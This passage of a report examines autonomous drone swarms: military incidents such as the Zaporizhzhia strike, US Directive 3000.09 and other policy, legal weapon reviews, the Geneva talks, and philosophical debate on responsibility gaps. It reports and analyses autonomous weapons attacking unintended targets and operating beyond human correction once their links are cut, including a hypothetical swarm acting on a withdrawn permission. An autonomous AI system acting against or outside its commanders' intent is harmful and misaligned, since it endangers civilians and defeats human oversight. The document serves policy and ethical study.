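With nine real missiles, more than half of all alarms would then be false, even though the system correctly identified 99.975 percent of friendly flights. A crew trained to trust every alarm would shoot down about ten friendly aircraft. The same arithmetic applies to a swarm searching for a few armed vehicles among thousands of civilian ones.

The panel blamed poor identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, weak data links between air defence systems, and largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

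Hawley, who led the Army's research on how to avoid more such incidents, agrees that crews trusted the machine too much but doubts that people can supervise one reliably. Long periods without incident dull their attention, and operators who rarely take control lose the skill to do it. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases and learn when to trust the machine. The Army changed some of its training after 2003, but similar mistakes still happened in later software tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. The panel's remedy therefore seems to be needed but not enough on its own.

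### Weapons that search for targets

Air defence may be a poor guide to weapons that attack. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the argument that armed forces already have autonomous weapons because they have the Aegis air defence system. Aegis reacts to incoming threats while a person watches and can turn it off. Scharre thinks a robot that hunts for targets without supervision carries a vastly different risk.

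The US military has controlled such weapons mainly by limiting where they search and what they recognise. Work gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. A person selects a group of vehicles, and the bomb releases 40 small munitions over them, each able to find its own armoured vehicle. One bomb can cover up to about 1,500 by 500 feet.

Engineers also developed a small missile called LOCAAS, which could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, an area about 2,300 times as large. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service. Officials worried that it would attack the wrong thing, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let people intervene, but it would have cost more and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit.

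### Small swarms in Gaza and Ukraine

The Economist article in The Straits Times credits Israel with the first use of a drone swarm in combat, in Gaza in 2021, to track down Hamas groups firing rockets. How the drones communicated is unclear, so it is impossible to tell how much of the search they divided up themselves. The article does not report who set the swarm's limits, whether anyone could change them in flight, or whether the drones attacked targets or only found them.

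In early 2024, drones in Ukraine still worked in "stacks rather than swarms", according to *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security. Several pilots would coordinate their drones through software or ordinary communications. Ukrainian companies have since supplied software that lets drones do some of this coordination themselves.

Two such systems are Sine Engineering's Pasika and one made by Swarmer. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, described the company's latest work in an interview with Kryzhanivska (2026) for the newsletter *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, and in other interviews that the newsletter summarised. The table compares these accounts with the three-drone group that The Straits Times described as Swarmer's first reported success, in September 2025.

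| | Pasika | Swarmer, first reported success | Swarmer, as its chief executive describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Size not given | One scout and two bombers | Ten or more small attack drones |
| Operator's role | Identifies the targets and orders the strikes | Finds the target with the scout | Sets an area and the types of target |
| Drones' role | Fly to the area and orbit until ordered to strike | Bombers engage the target automatically | Find the targets and share out the attacks |

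In the first two columns, a person finds the target, while in the third, a person describes a kind of target and the drones look for it. The third arrangement delegates much more to the drones, even though one operator is in charge in each case.

Swarmer reports more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, tests with up to 25 drones, and software that can handle a swarm of 690. These larger figures come from the company, which sold shares on Nasdaq in March 2026 and so has a commercial reason to present its progress favourably. The mission count doesn't show how many drones took part each time or whether they shared out targets. Kupriienko himself says that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely because it is hard to build radio networks for bigger groups.

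An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. This account is evidence of military usefulness, but it doesn't show how often the drones hit the wrong target.

Kupriienko compares Swarmer's approach to a kill box. The person who assigns the task must make sure the area has no civilians, as with a rocket launcher, and the drones work within priorities set beforehand. But he also says an operator can step in if a single drone goes wrong, while with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". If so, the area has to stay free of civilians until the last drone has finished. US forces must also identify each target in a kill box, so clearing the area of civilians is not enough.

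Kupriienko accepts that a drone's mistake could spread through the swarm, and says the company tests its software to reduce errors and trace each one to its cause. The company has good reason to fix such errors but much less reason to publish them.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, a Molniya, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told The New York Times that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that once it was close, its software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognise (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The drone did not reach the tanks. It struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people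 sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The group was not necessarily a swarm. No account describes the drones dividing up targets, and without radio they could have coordinated only by some other means, such as sight, which Russia's V2U drones reportedly use.

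Investigators found cameras in wreckage in the city but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which types of target it would attack.

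This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims about autonomous weapons, but it is incomplete. Reporters saw the remains of two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out. Readers depend on Ukrainian investigators for what that drone carried and what its software did.

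The experts also disagree about how autonomous it was. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it "a preprogrammed tool". Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, took a middle position in Salon, describing a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting than the V2U is capable of.

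Much of this disagreement is about what counts as the target. People chose the petrol station and the software chose a propane tank there, which could be seen as the target or only as the point to aim at. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or "specific target groups" that a person has selected, and the tanks at one station could be such a group. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers a weapon autonomous if it selects its target without human intervention, so that the user may not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. By that standard, the drone looks autonomous.

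The published descriptions of the code do not show whether the drone would have attacked similar tanks behind a school if it had drifted off course. If the software accepted tanks as targets only within the station's boundary, people had set a fairly tight limit, but if it accepted any tank in view, the drone was searching for targets across whatever area it happened to reach.

For the people at the apartment building, what the drone is called matters less than what it was ordered to attack. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. Even if its software had worked perfectly, the drone would have attacked a petrol station in a city. It hit a wall instead, so its perception or steering also failed. It had no radio link, so nobody could call it off when people came into view.

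Russia and Ukraine already use drones that lock on to a target after an operator has picked it, so that they can finish the attack if jamming cuts the signal. The autonomous Molniya was deliberately designed without a link to an operator, which protects it from jamming but also prevents its own side from correcting a mistake. In July, Ukraine reported its first confirmed interception of one, which it had shot down, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

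### The reported test near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said in July that Ukraine had used one with no radio link in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it, Salon reported.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a summary of a New Scientist report, describes a test about two years earlier in which ten quadcopters reportedly flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and adds that the drones cut their communications link before searching for targets.

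The only source for the claim is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. He has a stake in the matter because he thinks Ukraine should relax its ban on autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, but it would have reason to keep quiet about one that conflicts with its rules. McAuliffe also notes reports that the drones were preprogrammed, which would make it doubtful that they selected their targets. The second Small Wars Journal article calls them a swarm but describes no coordination between them.

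If the account is accurate, the instruction hardly limited the drones. "Everything" would include a medic, a soldier trying to surrender and a resident who had stayed behind, so their safety depended entirely on where the drones searched. Neither article identifies who chose the area. Once the link was cut, nobody could narrow the instruction. The articles report no mistaken attacks, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because drones without a link may leave no video or operator log.

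### Changing the rules of a swarm in combat

No commander in these cases changed a rule of engagement inside a swarm that was already flying. The changes to Patriot's rules went to human crews between engagements. Pasika's operator can order orbiting drones to strike, but that is a new task under existing rules. The Golden Horde bombs received only a new target, and that was on a test range.

There is almost no public evidence that changing a swarm's rules works under jamming, with some drones lost and the rest under fire. Armed forces may have made such changes in secret, and the companies' software may allow them. A failed update would be hard to recognise afterwards. Investigators could learn which version of the rules a drone was carrying from an intact, unencrypted computer like the ones from Zaporizhzhia, but they would also need the sender's records to learn whether a commander had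 sent a newer one.

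## What do military policy and international law require of these limits?

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, including swarms. The law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to any weapon, and some governments have added policies. The United States adopted the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, according to a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks. Several of its requirements closely resemble the limits a commander might load into a swarm.

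### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of armed systems. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander could probably meet the requirement by choosing an area, a time limit and a type of target before launch, if the choices were careful enough.

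A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone cut off by jamming can't get that input, so it has to break off. If the commander has allowed attacks in Area Blue until 18:00 and the jammed drone would reach its target at 18:02, it must break off the attack, however valuable the target.

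The directive does not mention swarms or specify whether the constraints apply to each machine or to the whole group. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" suggests that the group's total damage matters too, because it includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. Eight drones can together cause such damage even if each stays within its own cap.

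Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires general tests of whether the AI is robust and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly, but it sets no pass mark. Operators' displays must clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the machine will take by itself. In 2003, a Patriot officer's order to ready the launchers caused one to fire, and such a display might have warned the officer that this would happen.

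Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, don't need this review. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

The wording of a swarm's orders can therefore decide whether the review applies. A swarm ordered to attack "the column on the north road" is semi-autonomous, even if its drones decide among themselves which vehicles each will hit. If its operators can also order it to attack "any tanks in Area Blue", it is an autonomous weapon. The Golden Horde bombs seem to have been semi-autonomous, since a person had already selected their targets. Swarmer's latest software, as its chief executive describes it, would count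 as autonomous because the operator sets only an area and types of target. Some orders are ambiguous. "The enemy armour in Area Blue" could mean twelve tanks that a scout saw an hour ago, or any tank that turns up.

The directive also exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target only equipment and an operator can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. A supervised swarm that shot down incoming drones could qualify, but not if it also attacked the soldiers who had launched them.

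The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review when military need is urgent. Legislative text from the U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, provides for notifying Congress of these waivers. Outsiders otherwise learn very little about the review process. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

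There is some evidence that Pentagon programmes don't always follow a related set of guidelines, the department's tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten AI weapons and tools. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment, as reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the directive also requires monitoring of weapons in service, and that requirement would achieve little if the people building the weapons don't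 know who will do the monitoring.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. On 23 September *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 edition as current. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new edition by early December, although it may have issued one privately. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to American policy, and what the update will change is unknown.

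The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is general. The new directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers while keeping systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to keep or drop the requirement for human judgement over the use of force.

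Its definition of controllability could cause difficulty for swarms. To be controllable, a system must let people monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. On a strict reading, a swarm would stop being controllable as soon as jamming cut its radio link. An expiring permission could perhaps count as corrective action arranged in advance, but nobody would be able to monitor the outcome. The Pentagon will have to decide whether a swarm must be controllable throughout its flight or only while its communications work.

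Another clause would help limit force. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore could not issue an unapproved routine update that changed what a swarm recognised as a tank. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations. The memorandum thus keeps accountability within the chain of command and gives no role to outside regulators, as the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, points out. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so some of the new policy may never become public.

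People outside government have suggested what the update should contain. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated rather than replaced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a larger change, treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Because the directive applies only to weapons, software on a headquarters computer could choose targets for a hundred simple drones without the review it would need aboard an armed drone. The CSIS proposal would close that gap, but its drafters would need to avoid also covering programs that only draw maps or sort photographs.

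Congress could also write limits into law, and the Pentagon could not change those limits by reissuing a directive. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A Senate panel approved rules on military AI that summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill's future was still uncertain in mid-November, after the midterm elections (Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*).

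### The new targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine, which is separate from the weapons policy in Directive 3000.09, covers how American staffs choose what to attack. The military approved a revised version of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as having a human initiate actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move a person from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

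A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the official's assurance goes further than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons once senior officials have approved them. The assurance also depends on which decisions count as critical, and because it concerns AI, it may not cover older automation such as Patriot's automatic mode.

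Remarks like this can also mislead the armed forces. The former official in War on the Rocks recalls that many people inside the Pentagon thought the original directive prohibited autonomous weapons. An officer who hears that a human is always in the loop might reasonably make the same mistake.

Under the doctrine, the military must also avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. AI in targeting requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the document does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for compliance with the law and the ROE. According to the same report, several targeting experts hope that more automation could prevent some mistakes, for instance by checking proposed targets against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. A swarm's rule-checking layer could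 run a similar check if someone kept its map up to date.

### What other governments have committed themselves to

In its published policy, which dates from 2022, the British government said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It also said that weapons which select and attack targets must have human involvement appropriate to the context. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels", this does not specify how much involvement is required. David Omand's proposal that commanders should set moral weights for a machine is a former official's opinion, not British policy.

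NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including clear human responsibility and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles apply to AI in general and set no separate limits for autonomous weapons, which each member state regulates for itself.

China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2022 paper it proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" ones, meaning those with all five of these features: they are lethal, act without any human involvement throughout the mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A swarm that obeyed a recall signal would be allowed because it could be stopped, so the proposal would prohibit very little that an army is likely to want.

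Russia has argued at the UN that existing law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons, and it voted against General Assembly resolutions on them in 2023 and 2024. Its commanders must still comply with that existing law when they use a drone like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia.

The evidence on Ukraine's policy consists mostly of remarks. The developer in the Chasiv Yar case wants to relax a ban on autonomous targeting, but that ban is hard to reconcile with former defence minister Fedorov's account of the strikes in Crimea. Perhaps the ban has exceptions or has changed, but neither man's remarks show what a Ukrainian commander is allowed to order today.

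### When does a changed swarm need a new review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review every new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States is not, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton. Article 36 prescribes no review procedure and does not require states to publish the results.

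American military lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. Even if it passes, they may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* explains. A small drone with an ordinary explosive charge would probably pass easily if a person steered it. If software picks the targets, whether the drone is indiscriminate depends on what the software can recognise and where commanders intend to use it.

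At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers asked when a software update to an autonomous weapon requires a new legal review. They discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that the weapons no longer recognise them. Engineers respond by retraining the software, perhaps within hours, and the enemy then tries something else.

One view is that an update usually doesn't need a new legal review, because the drone, its warhead and its intended targets haven't changed and the update only restores an ability that reviewers have already approved. Armies have always changed their ROE and target lists without reviewing every rifle again. Delay can also leave troops with weapons that no longer work. In the Lieber Institute article, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, both US Army officers, suggest that headquarters could review the basic system once and let lawyers in the theatre of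 war review later modifications. They would also define "substantial modification" more strictly, but they don't say when retraining becomes one.

The opposite answer is that the recognition software largely determines who is at risk from a weapon that chooses its own targets. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, in ways that are often hard to understand. Software trained to recognise a tank under a layer of tyres may also mistake a farm trailer loaded with tyres for one. On this view, replacing the software can matter more than replacing the warhead, which nobody would do without a review.

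American rules partly support each side, because different changes trigger different checks. Pentagon policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Under Army policy, a change that soldiers make in the field invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially alters the weapon's intended use or expected effects. The Pentagon also requires a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Later changes also need appropriate testing to show that they have not weakened critical safety features. A software update might therefore need new tests but no new senior approval.

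Applied to a swarm, these tests suggest roughly the following answers.

| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller area, earlier expiry or extra no-strike site | No | The swarm may do less than reviewers approved |
| New order of priority among approved targets | Usually not | Prohibitions still apply, if they are separate from the weights |
| Move from open sea to a city | Yes, unless already approved | The surroundings and the risk to civilians are different |
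| New target class, such as people as well as vehicles | Yes | The swarm may attack something reviewers did not consider |
| Retrained recognition software | Disputed | The targets are the same on paper, but the mistakes may differ |
| A leader decides instead of a unanimous vote | Probably | The risk of attacking a civilian truck could rise a hundredfold |
| Eighty drones instead of eight | Probably | Group behaviour can change sharply with size |

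The last two rows are easy to miss, because every drone in the group could be identical to one already approved. Someone has to review the group itself as a weapon, including its composition rule and the sizes at which commanders may use it.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if reviewers approved a range of settings instead of a single configuration. They might approve a swarm for use against armoured vehicles outside towns, with permissions lasting up to 60 seconds and no more than five strikes. A commander could then change the rules within that range at any time, and the rule-checking layer would reject anything outside it. This works well for boundaries, times and numbers, but not for retraining, because nobody can specify in advance how a retrained network will behave. Each new version would still need testing before use.

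Speed would remain a problem. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the Pentagon must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, yet a large correction could send the weapon back for another senior review. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a target of ten days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If a developer retrained its software every two days, it would have produced five newer versions by the end of a ten-day review. Hegseth's memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That rule is sensible for a net or a jammer, but it is hard to know whether retrained software creates a new risk before anyone has checked.

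Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development. Advisers could catch a bad design before engineers built later versions on it. However, the companies would decide whether to ask for advice, and an adviser who helped to shape a weapon might find it harder to reject. The plan would make the final review faster, but someone independent would still have to carry it out.

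### What the Geneva conference decided

The UN has discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 states agreed on basic elements for a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. The convention's review conference followed in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November.

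The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The experts will make recommendations on that, and a binding protocol is one option. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported.

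The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding text immediately, as 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before. It wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed that the rest be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians, with limits on the duration, area and scale of each use.

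This would still allow some swarms. One that spent ten minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for warships might be lawful, but one that hunted for soldiers in a trench would not be. Ukraine could probably still use Pasika against infantry assaults, because its operator identifies the targets and orders the strikes.

In a report they adopted by consensus in 2023, the experts concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. "Scale" is especially relevant to swarms because it could cover the number of drones or strikes as well as the area. But the report gives no figures, and "when necessary" lets each state decide whether it needs a limit. If a binding protocol used the same words, countries might disagree about whether a swarm allowed to search 62 square miles for an hour complied.

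Governments that prefer to rely on existing law argue that it already prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon. New rules could become outdated quickly or prohibit machines that would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. A treaty would be hard to verify because an inspector who saw a swarm on the ground could not tell what its software would permit the next day. Some American defence leaders have argued that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

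Supporters of binding limits reply that existing law was written for human decisions and doesn't specify how long a weapon may search or how much its commander must know about what it will find. National policies fill some of these gaps, but governments can withdraw them. In the United States, a presidential memorandum was enough to reopen the directive, and a single official can waive the senior review it requires.

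Existing law covers the result of an attack, and a state that ignores that law would probably ignore a new treaty too. But the law gives little guidance to a staff officer who has to set a limit in minutes or square kilometres before launch, and shared limits would help most with that decision. The difficulty of verifying compliance is a serious objection to any rule about "human control", which leaves few traces in a machine. The objection is weaker against a ban on targeting people, because investigators can sometimes recover a drone's software and read which types of target it would attack.

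The convention works by consensus, so a single state could block a binding protocol when the mandate ends in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties.

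## Who is responsible when a swarm breaks the rules?

Suppose six drones are searching a road for armed trucks. Two of them must identify a vehicle as a target before either may attack, and their permission to attack lasts 120 seconds from each renewal. At 14:00, just after a renewal, the commander learns that buses are taking families out of a nearby village along this road, and withdraws the permission. Four drones receive the message, but jamming has cut off the other two. The operator sees four confirmations and waits, since the other two replies may only have been lost on the way back. Ninety seconds later, the two drones that missed the message mistake a bus for an armed truck, and one attacks it, killing eleven people.

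The commander had forbidden the attack, and every drone followed the rules it carried. A staff officer had chosen the 120 seconds, the manufacturer had set the quorum (the number of drones that must agree) at two, and a contractor had trained the software that misidentified the bus. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a wrong has been done and no person can fairly answer for it.

### Sparrow's argument

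The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine hasn't malfunctioned. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify the killing, and a person who did the same would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs as follows:

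1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths.
2. The programmers can't justly answer for what the machine chose.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. So it is wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow argues that respect for the enemy requires a person to be responsible for killing them. He says that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are owed an explanation. He allows for accidents, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

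If the programmers warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer took on that risk. A machine that learns will also make choices its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Commanders already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, because they accept that risk when they give the order to fire. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning covers existing weapons. But if a machine really chose its own targets, the commander's orders would influence its actions but not determine them, and at some point it would be unfair to punish the commander for the machine's choice.

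Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever be able to. If one could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as serious as sending a human soldier.

Sparrow's argument therefore concerns machines that are too independent to count as tools but not developed enough to take the blame. The drones that attacked the bus don't fit this description. They applied an out-of-date permission to a vehicle they had misidentified, so by Sparrow's reasoning the responsibility stays with people. That responsibility is hard to assign because many people each contributed a small part.

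### Does someone always accept the risk?

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to reject the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks that commanders don't fully control child soldiers, who are also too young to blame. Simpson and Müller reply that the adults who arm and lead them are plainly responsible, because it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it. For the same reason, it is negligent to let a learner driver drive alone. This argument is convincing for a commander who knows that a weapon is unreliable, but it applies less to one who had good reason to trust it.

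In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This would guarantee that someone is answerable, and it would be less unfair than blaming someone who never agreed. But if the commander of the six drones had agreed to this, the one person who tried to stop the attack would be punished, and whoever set the quorum at two would have no reason to reconsider it.

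Others deny that these weapons raise a new problem. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two officers who taught law at the US Naval War College, think that existing law, weapons reviews and military command are enough. They compare an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines, which has some freedom in how it carries out a mission but must stay within its orders and the ROE. But a court can try a Marine who ignores those orders, and it can't try a machine. In the bus case, investigators are right to treat the drones as tools and look to the people behind them, but this doesn't tell them which of those people are responsible.

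Simpson and Müller take a more detailed answer from engineering. A bridge has a tolerance level, meaning the conditions it must withstand. If the limit is 5 tonnes and someone drives a 7-tonne truck across, the driver is responsible for the collapse. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building it to survive such a flood would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

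Some products can be judged only over many uses. If the standard for a malaria drug allows it to cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets that standard. Even if the company deserves no blame, it still answers for the harm because it knowingly sold a product that could cause it. Simpson and Müller therefore think that when killer robots cause harm, there may be no one to blame, but someone is still responsible.

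Regulators could set the highest acceptable rate at which the six drones attack under a withdrawn permission. If the limit was 1 flight in 1,000 and tests had shown 1 in 50, the people who approved the system deserve blame. If the drones met the limit, perhaps nobody does. However, the bus passengers never agreed to the limit and gained nothing from it, and armed forces would probably keep the figure secret. Simpson and Müller accept that the imposed risk must be fair, so they want governments to regulate these weapons. But a regulator on the attacking side may give the passengers' safety too little weight.

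### Criminal law and the need for intent

To convict someone of a war crime at the International Criminal Court (ICC), a prosecutor generally has to prove that the person acted with intent and knowledge. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's governing treaty, sets this requirement, which is met if the person knew the result would follow in the ordinary course of events. Going ahead despite foreseeing that the result might happen is not enough, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), which cites the court's ruling in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga.

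Additional Protocol I sets a lower standard, requiring only that the accused acted "wilfully", which lawyers have read to include recklessness. The staff officer who chose 120 seconds might have known that jamming could leave a drone still holding a permission that had been withdrawn, and accepted that risk. That could be reckless under the protocol if the risk was large and easy to reduce, but the ICC would probably acquit the officer.

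*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), by Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examines other ways a prosecution might fail. Bo imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians while its operator fails to stop it. The treaties define these crimes as actions, such as "launching" or "directing" an attack. Under most national laws, failing to act can be a crime if the person had a duty to act, but the drafters of the Rome Statute removed a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what that removal means. Taking precautions carelessly violates the law of armed conflict, but neither treaty makes it a crime in itself.

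The operator must also have been able to act. Waiting ninety seconds could matter in court if resending the withdrawal through a relay aircraft would have reached the two drones. But if the jamming blocked every route, the operator could not have fulfilled the duty.

Another gap Bo identifies is that neither treaty defines a separate war crime, in those terms, for an attack that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians, although such an attack is unlawful. Courts have sometimes prosecuted these attacks as attacks on civilians, but that charge fits poorly when nobody was aiming at civilians and the fault lay in taking a risk.

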